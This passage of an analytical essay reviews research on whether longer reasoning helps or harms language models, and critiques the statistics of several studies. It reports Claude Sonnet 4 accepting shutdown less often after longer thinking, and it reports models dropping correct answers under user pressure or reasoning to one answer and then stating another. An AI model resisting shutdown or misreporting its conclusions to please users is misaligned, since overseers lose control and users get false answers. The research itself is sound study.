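QwQ's extra derivations of 2 + 3 wasted tokens but did no other harm. Harmful overthinking matters more for the argument about settled decisions, because an agent that tends to talk itself out of right answers has a reason to leave decisions closed even if computing is free. Two papers from 2026 disagree about how often this happens. Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, conclude that past about 7,000 tokens, further thinking loses more right answers than it finds. Zhou and colleagues, in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, conclude that models rarely lose a right answer, and that accuracy often seems to fall at long budgets only because the chains still running are the ones working on harder problems. (The two lead authors are Shu Zhou and Jianghong Zhou respectively.)

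### Making models use longer budgets

Shu Zhou and colleagues tested two open 32-billion-parameter models, DeepSeek-R1-32B and s1-32B, mainly on the 60 problems of the 2024 and 2025 AIME. They set 32 token budgets, from 500 to 16,000 in steps of 500, and made the models use each budget in full by appending "Wait" whenever a model was about to finish early. They also removed randomness from the choice of tokens, so a model would always continue the same text in the same way.

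R1-32B got 28.2% of the problems right with 500 tokens, 46.5% with 4,000 and 53.8% with 8,000. Its accuracy peaked at 55.8% with 12,000 tokens and was 54.9% with 16,000. The other model, s1-32B, peaked at 47.6% with 12,000 tokens and fell to 45.8%.

R1-32B's score fell by 0.9 points, or about half a problem out of 60. Shu Zhou and colleagues resampled their data to get a 95% confidence interval of −1.4 to −0.4 points, and conclude that the decline is real. That interval is hard to believe. Resampling 60 problems leaves out any particular problem more than a third of the time, so a net loss of one problem should not be distinguishable from zero. The percentages are also odd, because a model that answers each of 60 problems once can score 55.0% or 56.7%, but not 55.8%. Perhaps the published figures average several runs, but the paper describes only one.

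The decline was larger on the 198 science questions of GPQA Diamond. R1-32B's accuracy peaked at 55.6% with 10,000 tokens and fell to 53.1% with 16,000, or about five fewer correct answers.

Shu Zhou and colleagues read 80 randomly chosen cases in which R1-32B changed from a right answer to a wrong one on the AIME problems. In 54 of them, the model explicitly reconsidered the right answer and rejected it. In one of these, a counting problem, the model had reached the right answer, 220, by 4,000 tokens. By 8,000 it had rechecked the answer with another approach, decided that it "may have overcounted", reconsidered the boundary cases, and changed its answer to 198. In 16 other cases, the model made a mistake while trying a second valid method. In the remaining 10, its output became repetitive and the answer changed for no clear reason.

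These cases are good evidence that models sometimes reason their way from a right answer to a wrong one. They are weak evidence on whether reconsidering is harmful on average, because Shu Zhou and colleagues read only the cases that ended in wrong answers. Models also go back over boundary cases when they are correcting real mistakes, and a fair comparison would include those successes. The passage that led to 198 begins with "Wait", which the experimenters append when a model would otherwise finish, so they may have prompted the double-checking themselves.

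### A count of answer changes that does not add up

The claim that thinking becomes harmful after about 7,000 tokens comes from a count of how often R1-32B's answers changed between one budget and the next on the AIME problems. For each starting budget, Shu Zhou and colleagues say that they count all the changes from there up to 16,000 tokens. Some of their figures are:

| Starting budget | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
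|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 142 | 31 |
| 4,000 | 87 | 52 |
| 7,000 | 55 | 60 |
| 12,000 | 24 | 79 |
| 16,000 | 11 | 83 |

Counts like these cannot rise as the starting budget rises, because any change that happens after 12,000 tokens also happens after 1,000. The wrong-to-right column does fall, but the right-to-wrong column rises from 31 to 83. The last row should contain two zeros, because there is no budget above 16,000 tokens at which an answer could change.

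The counts are also inconsistent with the accuracy figures. The number of wrong-to-right changes minus the number of right-to-wrong changes must equal the change in the number of right answers. From 12,000 tokens on, the table implies a net loss of 55 right answers, but R1-32B had only about 33 at that point, and its reported accuracy fell by the equivalent of half a problem.

The right-to-wrong column may count changes from the lowest budget up to the one in each row, which would explain why its numbers rise. But each row would then compare losses at short budgets with gains at long ones, and 7,000 tokens would have no special significance. Even so, the totals would be 142 gains and 83 losses, a net gain of 59, but the accuracy figures imply a net gain of about 16.

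The results for s1-32B contain a smaller inconsistency. Its accuracy supposedly fell by an average of 0.2 points per 500 tokens between 8,000 and 12,000 tokens, but the reported accuracy rises from 47.1% to 47.6% over that range.

So the 7,000-token threshold is best ignored, along with the other ratios of losses to gains that Shu Zhou and colleagues calculate the same way. The general shape of the accuracy curve is more believable, since it doesn't depend on the count and other experiments also find gains that start large and then shrink. On these problems, going from 12,000 to 16,000 tokens barely changed accuracy.

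Shu Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the decline was an artifact of appending "Wait". They let R1-32B stop on its own on 560 problems. It was right 71.9% of the time when it wrote fewer than 4,000 tokens and 44.7% when it wrote more than 12,000. They take this as confirmation that long thinking does harm, although they also say that the long chains tended to be on harder problems. A model that writes more when a problem is hard would produce the same pattern even if every extra token helped.

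### Why unfinished chains look worse

Jianghong Zhou and colleagues describe a related mistake in reading curves of accuracy against budget. Researchers often average only over the chains still running at each budget. Suppose ten chains are running at 2,000 tokens, five on easy problems and five on hard ones. If all ten stopped there, the five easy chains and one hard chain would answer correctly, so accuracy is 60%. The easy chains then finish. By 4,000 tokens only the five hard chains are still running, and two of them would answer correctly, so accuracy is 40%. The curve falls by 20 points even though no chain lost a correct answer and one gained one.

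This is a survivorship effect. To separate it from real changes in the answers, let *A*(*T*) be 1 if the answer forced at budget *T* is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let τ be the length at which a chain ends. *M*(*T*) is the average of *A*(*T*) over the chains still running at *T*, meaning those with τ ≥ *T*. For a longer budget *T′*,

*M*(*T′*) − *M*(*T*) = E[ *A*(*T′*) − *A*(*T*) | τ ≥ *T′* ] + ( E[ *A*(*T*) | τ ≥ *T′* ] − E[ *A*(*T*) | τ ≥ *T* ] )

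The first term on the right is the change in accuracy among the chains that last until *T′*, and it is the only term that measures how further thinking changed the chains' answers. In the example, the five hard chains went from 20% to 40%, a change of +20 points. The part in round brackets is those chains' accuracy at the earlier budget minus the accuracy of all the chains running at that point. In the example, it is 20% minus 60%, or −40 points.

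Jianghong Zhou and colleagues applied this to six small reasoning models on the harder problems of MATH500. Each chain ran until the model answered or reached 4,096 tokens. Every 512 tokens, they made a copy of the chain give an answer, without interrupting the original. The table shows the changes between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, in percentage points. The first two rows are the main experiments, on 367 and 262 problems.

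| Model | Accuracy among unfinished chains | Change in the same chains' answers | Change in which chains remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −8.3 | +8.5 | −16.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | −4.4 | +20.0 | −24.4 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | −9.3 | +16.6 | −25.9 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning (3.8B) | −7.5 | +9.1 | −16.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −2.6 | +7.6 | −10.2 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | +7.1 | +8.7 | −1.7 |

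In every row, the chains that kept going improved. Wherever the curve falls, it is because the chains that finished early were more often right.

The middle column adds up four steps of 512 tokens, and the group of chains gets smaller at each step, so it doesn't mean that any one group of 7B chains improved by 20 points. The gains had mostly stopped by the last step, when the 1.5B model's unfinished chains changed by −0.7 points and the 7B model's by +2.1, neither clearly different from zero. When Jianghong Zhou and colleagues let the 1.5B model continue to 16,384 tokens, the chains still running after 4,096 improved by a further 7.9 points, but the confidence interval ran from −4.4 to +21.8, which is compatible with a modest loss.

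Selection can explain much of the decline among chains that R1-32B finished by itself. Jianghong Zhou and colleagues sorted their own chains by length and found that accuracy fell by about 9 points for every extra 512 tokens. Most of that fall came from chains that reached the token limit without finishing. Among chains that ended before the limit, accuracy fell by only 2.4 points per 512 tokens for the 1.5B model and 1.1 for the 7B model.

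But selection cannot explain the main curve in *When More Thinking Hurts*, because Shu Zhou and colleagues kept all 60 AIME problems in the average at every budget. The curve's decline between 12,000 and 16,000 tokens may be noise, or it may result from making a model continue when it was about to stop. Jianghong Zhou and colleagues didn't test that kind of continuation. The figures are very unreliable, which is unfortunate because making a model continue after it has tried to answer is closer to reopening a settled decision than letting it finish its first attempt is.

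### How often a right answer is lost

Accuracy can improve on average even if some chains lose correct answers. To look for such losses, Jianghong Zhou and colleagues took every chain from the 1.5B model that gave a correct answer at any checkpoint in the first 2,048 tokens, and ran four new continuations from the first such checkpoint. This gave them 379 starting points, chosen without regard to how the original chains ended. The model kept or recovered the correct answer in 96.4% of the continuations, so continuing lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 5.2). All four continuations ended correctly at 348 of the starting points. At least two ended wrong at 13 starting points, including 3 where all four did.

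They also ran eight new chains on each of the 367 problems, 2,936 in all. In 100 of these (3.4%), the model had the right answer at an early checkpoint but ended with a wrong one. In 249 others, it had no right answer at any checkpoint in the first 2,048 tokens but ended with one. Their plan, written before they saw any results, called for at least 30 correct-to-wrong changes in a first run of 367 chains, but they found only 10.

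The rate depends somewhat on what counts as having had the right answer. Forcing an answer every 256 tokens instead of every 512 raised the number of lost answers from 5 to 7 in a set of 240 chains, because it caught right answers that lasted only briefly. Requiring the same right answer at two checkpoints in a row lowered the rate for the 1.5B model to 2.2%. Counting any change from right to wrong between two checkpoints, even one the model later reverses, raises the rate to 10.9%, but most of those chains recovered by the end. Even a correct count of changes between neighbouring budgets would therefore greatly exaggerate how many right answers a model finally loses.

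The other models had similar rates, from 1.9% for Qwen3.5-2B to 3.4% for the 7B model. The 1.5B model's rate was 3.8% on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level problems of which it solved only about half. Model size made no visible difference. On the 262 problems that both main models attempted, each lost the right answer in exactly 9 chains. Nine chains are too few to establish much, and the largest model had 8 billion parameters. All the problems were also mathematical, so a model could usually check an answer by working it out again. The 3% rate therefore can't be assumed to hold for a 2026 frontier model that thinks for hundreds of thousands of tokens about a question with no agreed method.

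Ten of the 367 problems produced 40% of the losses. Jianghong Zhou and colleagues ran eight new continuations from each of the 12 points from which the original 1.5B chain had gone on to a wrong answer. From six of the points, the model reached the right answer at least six times out of eight, so the original loss was mostly bad luck. From the other six, it did so no more than twice, so something in how the model reasons about those problems reliably leads it away from the answer it would have given earlier.

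In 85 of these 96 continuations, the model gave no answer of its own within the 4,096-token limit, so the experimenters had to force one. They had to do this in only 28 of 96 continuations from 12 similar points where the original chain ended with the right answer. In the problematic chains, the model seems to wander without settling on an answer. But a larger budget didn't remove the losses. When Jianghong Zhou and colleagues raised the limit to 16,384 tokens, the share of chains that hit the limit fell from 44% to 11%, but the share that lost an early right answer was 3.3%, compared with 2.5% for the same chains cut off at 4,096.

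### What the agent does not know

The model can't avoid the 3.6-point loss by stopping as soon as it has a right answer, because it doesn't have the answer key that the researchers used to find the 379 points.

The yes-or-no example for Good's theorem showed that even a perfect reasoner loses accuracy on a sample restricted to initially right answers. A sample restricted to initially wrong answers would make further thinking look better than it is, because it could only correct those answers or leave them wrong.

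Jianghong Zhou and colleagues express this as a formula for a single step. Suppose the model would always give the same answer if stopped at a given point. If that answer is right, the next step lowers expected accuracy by the probability of losing it, and if it is wrong, the next step raises expected accuracy by the probability of finding the right one. An agent that can't tell whether its answer is right has to weight the possible loss and gain by how likely it is to be right already.

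Their 2,936 chains allow a rough estimate of when further thinking improves accuracy. The model had a right answer at an early checkpoint in 2,089 of them, and 4.8% of these ended wrong. Of the other 847, 29% ended right. If these rates applied however confident the model was, and *p* is the probability that its present answer is right, continuing would have a 0.048 × *p* chance of losing a right answer and a 0.29 × (1 − *p*) chance of gaining one. The two are equal when *p* is about 0.86. Below that, the model should continue if only accuracy matters. At *p* = 0.6, for instance, continuing would raise expected accuracy by almost 9 percentage points.

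The real threshold could be quite different, because the rates surely vary with confidence. A model that would give the same answer every time is presumably less likely to lose it when it is right, and may be less likely to recover when it is wrong. But the estimate shows how continuing can help in general despite a 3.6-point loss when the current answer is known to be right. An agent could use that loss as a reason to stop only if it had a fairly reliable sign that its answer is right, or that the problem is one of the few where continuing leads it astray. Even a perfect stopping rule would have added only about two percentage points of accuracy in the main experiments.

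The fear of spoiling a good answer is therefore a weak reason to keep a decision closed, unless the agent has already checked the answer well. An agent that is 60% sure should not avoid further thought for this reason, though it might still stop because thinking would take too long or cost too much money.

### Doubts from outside

People often reopen a decision because someone else questions it. Jianghong Zhou and colleagues tried something similar by inserting sentences into the 1.5B model's chain of thought at 96 of the 379 points where it had a right answer. The first insertion was written as if the model had found a mistake in an earlier step, judged its answer incorrect, and decided to redo the solution. When the model was forced to answer immediately afterwards, it was right 91.7% of the time. When it could finish its chain, it ended right 95.8% of the time, compared with 94.8% without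 the insertion. A general expression of doubt therefore did no measurable harm to the model's final answers.

The second insertion was a statement that there had been an error and that, "Rechecking carefully, the correct answer should be" a particular wrong value. For 60 points, this value was a wrong answer the model had often given to the same problem, and for another 30 it was the right answer plus one. The other 6 points had no suitable wrong answer. When the model had to answer immediately after this hint, it was right only 32.2% of the time and repeated the suggested value 64.4% of the time. But when it could continue, its final answer was right 93.6% of the time, compared with 94.4% without the hint, and matched the suggested value only 5.0% of the time.

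Unsurprisingly, a model that has to answer straight after a sentence announcing a wrong value repeats that value. Given room to think, the model nearly always returned to the right answer. The worst option was to stop it right after the hint, before it had examined the value, which would have lost most of the correct answers. Ignoring the hint altogether would have worked as well as thinking further.

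The results are less reassuring when a user challenges the answer in conversation. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, asked Qwen3-32B questions and then challenged its answer eight times in a row without offering new evidence. The challenges included simple doubt, appeals to emotion, expert opinion and majority opinion, and suggestions of a wrong answer. They tested the model on the same questions with thinking turned on and with it turned off.

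Qwen3-32B abandoned a correct first answer on 12.0% of a set of general-knowledge questions with thinking on and 30.1% with thinking off. On MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice test, the figures were 17.5% and 37.1%. On grade-school arithmetic, the figure with thinking on was only 4.3%. This difference between subjects is a reason for caution about the hint experiment, since a model can recompute a sum when challenged but has no comparable way to check a fact about anatomy.

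Li and colleagues then used another run of the model to read the chain of thought from the point where each answer first changed. On both multiple-choice tests, the reasoning still reached the right answer about half the time. For example, on a question about where tonsillar tissue is commonly found, the user asked "Are you sure?" and the model again reasoned to the correct option, C, but then told the user that the answer was D. GPT-4o also read 100 of the chains in which the first reading had found the right answer. It found the same answer in 86, no clear conclusion in 13 and a different conclusion in 1, so some of this reasoning was less decided than the first reading suggested.

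In these cases the model lost the right answer between the end of its reasoning and its reply, not during the further thinking. Just before the reply, the right option was still the most probable one in 84% of such cases, with an average probability of 0.82. Li and colleagues infer that something later in the process overrides the reasoning, especially when the user has named a particular wrong option. Part of the effect could be chance, though. If the model samples its answer from these probabilities, it will give a different option about one time in five, and the researchers selected the cases in which it did.

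Regenerating the reply to match the reasoning did not fix the problem. On the general-knowledge questions, 56% of these interventions did harm and only 13% corrected an error. Li and colleagues think this is because reasoning written under pressure mentions both the right option and the one the user prefers, and the new reply can give either one as the answer.

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, found something comparable in eight open and commercial models, including versions of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6. He gave them documents that contradicted facts they might already know, and varied whether the instructions told them to rely on their own knowledge. In 71 cases, a model gave opposite answers to the same question under different instructions. The two explanations had an average similarity of 0.784 (identical texts score 1), hardly less than the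 0.817 for pairs of explanations that led to the same answer. Claude, for example, twice described the same Japanese astronomer, with the same comet and the same second career as a guitar teacher. It rejected the document's claim that he was a politician one time, and partly accepted it the other, suggesting that another person with the same name might be one. Only GPT-4o's explanations changed clearly with the answer. The instructions differed too, so these are not pure cases of a model changing its mind, but they are another reason not to assume that a changed answer must come from changed reasoning.

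Thinking helped protect Qwen3-32B's right answers under pressure. With thinking on, it gave way on 12.0% of the general-knowledge questions, and in about half of those its reasoning no longer clearly supported the right answer, which works out to about 6% of questions. With thinking off, the corresponding figure was about 26%. So to keep more right answers under pressure, a model would have needed to refuse to change its answer, not refuse to think again.

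It is harder to say whether the model should refuse to change its answer when challenged, because Li and colleagues count only questions that it answered correctly at first. Some of its first answers were wrong, and the same challenges may have led it to correct a few of them. If it never changed its answers, it would keep those errors too. In ordinary conversation, a user who asks "Are you sure?" has sometimes noticed a mistake.

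## Where longer thinking helps, stalls or hurts, and whether newer models gain more from it

Most of the evidence so far comes from mathematics problems, on which small models seldom lost a right answer by thinking longer. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which longer thinking makes models worse. They tested nine models released in 2025, including Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, and found some such tasks.

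### Tasks built to make longer thinking fail

Two of the five main tasks are trivial counting questions. The model reads that you have an apple and an orange, then one to five pieces of irrelevant text, then a question about how many fruits you have. The answer is always 2. The irrelevant text consists of numerical statements (such as probabilities) in one task and snippets of Python code in the other. The third task is to predict a student's grade from habits such as hours of study and sleep. The fourth adds the habits and grades of 8 or 16 other students to the prompt. The fifth is a set of 200 logic puzzles in which the model uses a list of clues to match people to positions and jobs.

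Gema and colleagues varied the length of thinking in two ways. In the controlled setup, they prompted models with phrases such as "think harder" and a token budget, or used the effort setting for OpenAI's models. In the natural setup, they mentioned no budget, drew five answers to each question, sorted them by length, and compared the accuracy of the shorter and longer ones.

In the controlled setup, Opus 4 got nearly all the counting questions right without thinking. With long thinking, its accuracy fell to about 85–90% with the numerical distractors and about 80% with the Python ones. o3's accuracy stayed steady with the numerical distractors and improved with the Python ones, and R1's showed no clear fall with either. But in the natural setup, R1's accuracy with five numerical distractors was 70% for its shortest answers and 30% for its longest.

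R1's fall is more dramatic, but it is weaker evidence. A chain may run long because it went wrong early, in which case stopping sooner would not have corrected the answer. Opus 4's fall is more convincing because the experimenters changed the length themselves, but telling a model to think hard about whether an apple and an orange make two fruits could lead it to suspect a trick question.

The chains of thought show models considering the simple answer and then going back to the irrelevant material. Some of this happens because the models recognise a familiar type of problem. Gema and colleagues wrote questions that resemble famous paradoxes, such as one that gives the chance that two people in a room share a birthday and then asks how many rooms there are. o3 did better on these questions when they contained more distractors, apparently because the paradox was harder to recognise.

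In the controlled setup, longer thinking increased the errors of Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini when they predicted students' grades without examples. Opus 4 gradually gave less weight to study hours, the best predictor of the real grades, and more to sleep and stress. Showing it other students' grades corrected most of this without limiting its thinking, so the problem was a lack of data.

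In the natural setup, all models got worse at the logic puzzles as they thought longer. In the controlled setup, Opus 4's accuracy rose, fell and then recovered, and o3's showed no clear trend on most puzzle sizes. The abstract reports the decline for all models without limiting it to the natural setup.

Accuracy stayed high on four standard sets of arithmetic word problems, however long the models thought. One of these sets, GSM-IC, contains irrelevant sentences, so a distractor is not enough to make accuracy fall with longer thinking. Gema and colleagues designed their tasks to make accuracy fall, so their results show that longer thinking can do harm on simple questions, but not how often it does so in ordinary use.

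In one of their side experiments, the model answers questions such as how it feels about being unplugged in favour of a better assistant, which is closer to a decision than counting is. With longer thinking, the share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that accepted being turned off fell from 60% to 47%, while o3's rose from 72% to 76% and R1's barely moved. Most of the other safety questions showed no clear trend. When thinking does change a stated preference, there is no answer key to show whether the earlier or the later one was better.

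### Questions about facts

Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, gave 14 models factual questions from three benchmarks, without search access. They told most of the models to answer only when sure and otherwise say "I don't know". Accuracy mostly stayed flat as thinking got longer. o4-mini used more than eight times as many thinking tokens at its highest effort as at its lowest and got about the same share of questions right. GPT-5 gained 3 to 5 points from low to medium effort on the benchmark that requires combining several facts, but gained nothing more at high effort.

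With longer thinking, models often answered a larger share of questions wrongly. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, that share rose by about 9 percentage points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, more than 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for GPT-OSS-20B. Of GPT-OSS-20B's new wrong answers, 95% were to questions it had declined to answer at lower effort. Grok-3 mini and a 14-billion-parameter distilled version of R1 gave fewer wrong answers after longer thinking, but mainly because they declined more often.

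Measuring only accuracy would miss this, because "I don't know" and a wrong answer both count as not correct. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and declining to answer 0. If accuracy stays flat and wrong answers rise by 15 percentage points, longer thinking lowers the score by an average of 0.15 per question, even if the tokens are free. An agent that reasons its way from uncertainty to a false belief is worse off, even though it never had the right answer.

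Zhao and colleagues think confirmation bias is part of the cause. In one chain, GPT-OSS-20B guesses that a researcher received an honour "maybe in 2005", invents supporting details, and becomes fairly confident of the year. They also cite as evidence that wrong answers first appear 17% of the way through high-effort chains, compared with 46% at low effort. But the high-effort chains are more than eight times as long, so the wrong answers probably appear after more tokens, not fewer.

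Zhao and colleagues also offer the theoretical explanation that thinking can only rearrange information the model already has. A stranger's birthday can't be derived from general principles, so thinking won't produce it if the model hasn't stored it. This limits accuracy, but a model could still fall below the limit by failing to recall something it has stored. They acknowledge that some thinking can be better than none. Their argument fits best after the model has attempted recall, when the stop-now accuracy π is already close to the final accuracy Φ.

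### Newer models at higher effort

*Lost in the Noise* (2026) repeats Gema and colleagues' comparison of short and long answers. It reports that without distractors, longer answers were less accurate on two benchmarks and more accurate on two others, and that with misleading material in the prompt, they were less accurate on all four. The comparison again uses the natural setup, so it is still unclear whether length caused the errors.

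Most tests of 2026 models vary the effort setting instead, which is closer to the controlled setup. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ran eight models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, on the same tasks at different settings. On Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 tasks at high effort and 73 at extra-high. It solved 5 new tasks at the higher setting but failed 8 that it had solved before. All eight models failed some tasks at their highest effort that they had solved at their lowest.

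These reversals are much less worrying than they sound, because Sun and colleagues ran each task only once per setting, and a model that runs twice at the same setting will also solve some tasks only the first time. If each of the 13 tasks that changed had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as 8 to 5 would happen more than half the time. Sun and colleagues checked this with four runs per task on another benchmark and found reversals at rates comparable to chance.

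*CLASHarness* (2026), a test of computer use where several agents get in each other's way, gives a clearer comparison. At high effort, Claude Sonnet 5 passed 53 tasks it had failed at low effort and failed 11 it had passed. The same counts were 34 and 12 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 33 and 23 for Claude Opus 5. The Opus 5 result is compatible with no effect, and its pass rate was 23.5% at low effort, 25.3% at medium and 25.2% at high. None of the models with published comparisons got significantly worse.

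How much effort helps depends heavily on how hard the task is for the model. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) tests whether models can tell which meaning of a word a sentence uses. GPT-5.5 went from 95.0% at its lowest effort to 95.6% at its highest, while the much weaker GPT-5 Nano went from 77.0% to 84.3%. On the maze puzzles in *From Pixels to BFS* (2026), GPT-5.5 solved 15 without reasoning, 92 at low effort and 96 at medium, so nearly all the gain came from the first step. More thinking didn't help the Claude models, which solved between 2 and 6 mazes at every setting, presumably because the mazes were too hard for them. Among 19 open models, *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that accuracy flattened early on easy mathematics and much later on competition problems and GPQA.

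Gains from longer thinking don't always shrink smoothly. In *SciResearch-Eval* (2026), which tests scientific judgment, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.9 times better at high effort than at its default and 28 times better at extra-high effort, where its median output rose from 5,100 tokens to 47,000. Maximum effort brought no further gain. An agent that tried high effort, saw a modest improvement and extrapolated would have stopped just before the largest gain. The agent in the stock-prediction example had a similar problem, since its second piece of evidence was useful only if the agent was prepared to look at a third.

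The 2026 results mostly show gains that level off, with a few small drops that could be noise. None of these effort tests uses Gema and colleagues' questions, so they don't show whether newer Claude models would still do worse at counting fruit after long thinking.

### Budgets of millions of tokens

Effort settings cover a limited range, but the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has let agents work for much longer. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with limits between 5 million and 100 million tokens per run.

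The main experiment used six models released between May 2025 and March 2026, three from Anthropic and three from OpenAI, on five benchmarks. Each model ran ten times on each task. In half of the runs, the model was told after every submission whether its answer was right, and the run ended after a right answer. For HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, this feedback was a partial score. In the other half, the model was told only that its answer had been saved. In both cases, the model was then prompted to refine its answer or try something substantially different. A run also usually ended if the model submitted equivalent answers three times in a row.

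These budgets count the tokens a model reads as well as those it writes, and an agent typically rereads much of its history at each step. McFadyen and colleagues also capped thinking at 16,000 tokens per call. A 10-million-token run is therefore a long series of actions, tool results and fresh attempts, and thinking may be a small part of the total.

The table shows how many points the models gained on average from the largest budget that published tests typically use to the limit in this experiment. The last column gives the gain over all runs as points per tenfold increase in tokens.

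| Benchmark | Typical budget and new limit | Gain with feedback | Gain without feedback | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 to 5 million | 15.5 | 8.3 | 6.3 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million to 10 million | 11.9 | 11.4 | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.2 | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
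| HealthBench | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

McFadyen and colleagues say that the two software benchmarks have little left to gain, but Terminal-Bench looks that way mostly because they raised its budget by only about a third. It gained more per tenfold increase in budget than Humanity's Last Exam did. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it is based on 12 problems and varied a lot between models.

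A curve counts as flat if, at the token limit, it is rising by less than one point per tenfold increase in tokens. By this standard, all six models were still improving on Terminal-Bench, as were all ten that AISI had tested on a set of short hacking challenges. On HealthBench, all six had flattened within 16,000 tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam without feedback, five of the six flattened between 64,000 and 5 million tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models flattened earlier than the rest.

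### A curve that cannot fall

The scoring method used by McFadyen and colleagues prevents these curves from going down. They give a run full credit from its first correct submission onward, whatever the model submits afterwards. For HealthBench, they use the best score of any submission.

Counting a run as a success if any of its answers is right is reasonable when the model gets feedback, because it knows which answer was right and can stop. Without feedback, a model can submit a wrong answer, then the right one, then reconsider and finish with another wrong one. The curve still counts this run as a success, as it would a lucky guess. The gains without feedback therefore measure how often a model finds the right answer at some point, which can be well above how often its final answer is right.

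That is unfortunate, because the runs without feedback are the closest thing in the study to reopening a settled decision. The model has committed to an answer and then receives a prompt to think again, with no new evidence. A footnote gives a partial result. Success rates fell on most benchmarks when McFadyen and colleagues scored these runs by the first or the last submission instead. They fell most on HealthBench, where McFadyen and colleagues say models reach a correct answer "and then regress". They did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro, because the models kept correct answers once they had them.

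The footnote doesn't show how much of each fall comes from using the last submission. Only that part would be a cost of reconsidering, because it means that models replaced right answers with wrong ones. A lower score for first submissions only means that later attempts found some right answers.

HealthBench is also a poor place to look for abandoned answers because its grading is noisy. GPT-4o-mini, a language model, grades each response, and when McFadyen and colleagues checked it against two stronger models, its errors had a standard deviation of 0.24 on a scale where full marks are 1. They argue that these errors cancel out because they go in both directions. That is true of an average, but taking the maximum favors submissions that were graded too generously. If a model submitted three equally good answers and the errors were independent, the best score would be about 0.2 too high on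 average. The errors are probably not fully independent, so the real effect is smaller, but it would still make the last submission look worse than the best one even when the answers were equally good.

The flat parts of the curves also need careful reading, because a curve is bound to be flat at budgets that few runs reach. Without feedback, between 92% and 100% of runs on four of the five benchmarks, and 66% on Terminal-Bench, ended because the model kept repeating its answer, well before it ran out of tokens. This suggests that models often settle on an answer even when a prompt keeps inviting them to try something else, but it doesn't show what they would do if they had to continue.

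Feedback made the most difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where being able to resubmit raised success by 25 points with feedback and 9 without it. AISI's later post *More compute, more capability* suggests that extra computation helps most where agents can check their own work, for instance by running code, and less where feedback is absent or unreliable. An agent that reopens a decision is much better off if it can test the alternatives than if it only goes over the same considerations again.

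### Larger tasks and longer thought

Even when a benchmark curve rises up to 50 million tokens, an agent may gain nothing from thinking that long on many of the tasks, because most benchmarks mix tasks of very different sizes. Suppose three tasks need at least 1 million, 5 million and 20 million tokens. As the budget grows, the number of solved tasks goes from zero to three, and the average over many such tasks would be a smooth upward curve. But on each task, tokens spent after the solution add nothing. The curve rises because the smaller budgets were too small for the larger tasks, which has little to do with whether the agent should reconsider its solution to the smallest one.

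*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, a post from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, makes the same distinction by comparing an AI system's cost with a person's. If the system uses twice as many tokens on a task that would take a person twice as long, its relative cost hasn't changed, and the task just needs more work. The post reserves "inference scaling" for performance gains that come from spending more relative to what a person would cost. Its author expects each model's costs to grow in line with task size up to a point, after which extra computation gives much poorer returns, and expects more capable models to reach larger tasks before that happens. This is a hypothesis about the shape of the curves, and the post's graphs illustrate it with invented data.

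Some AISI data fit the first part. For 211 software tasks and 78 hacking challenges, AISI plotted the fewest tokens any agent needed against the time a skilled person would take. It found that tokens rise with human time to a power of about 0.7 to 1.0, where 1 means strict proportion. No model could complete a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI also says that hour-long tasks take millions of tokens and week-long ones billions, which is hard to reconcile with those powers. Even in strict proportion, if a one-hour task took 10 million tokens, a 40-hour task would take 400 million.

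This matters for Bratman's argument because carrying out a long plan and reconsidering it use the same token budget. An agent that needs 30 million tokens to finish a task has a reason not to use 5 million of them reconsidering whether it should have started. The AISI curves show only that an agent can make good use of the 30 million.

### What newer models gain

McFadyen and colleagues compared release dates with scores at the largest budget, using a rank correlation that equals 1 when every newer model beats every older one. It was 0.94 on the hacking challenges, 0.87 on both Terminal-Bench and FrontierMath, 0.73 on Humanity's Last Exam, 0.41 on SWE-Bench Pro and 0.07 on HealthBench. Newer models thus usually end up higher. (On FrontierMath, they may also have seen some of the public problems in training.)

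A newer model can end higher without gaining more from extra tokens, because it might be better by the same amount at every budget. The gain is measured by how fast each model's curve rises per tenfold increase in tokens once the model has begun to solve tasks. The correlation between this slope and release date was again 0.94 on the hacking challenges, but 0.60 on FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench, 0.20 on SWE-Bench Pro and about zero on the other two benchmarks. With only six models, a correlation of 0.60 or more would arise by chance about 7% of the time. The claim that newer models gain more from a larger budget is therefore well supported for hacking, plausible for FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench, and unsupported for the other three.

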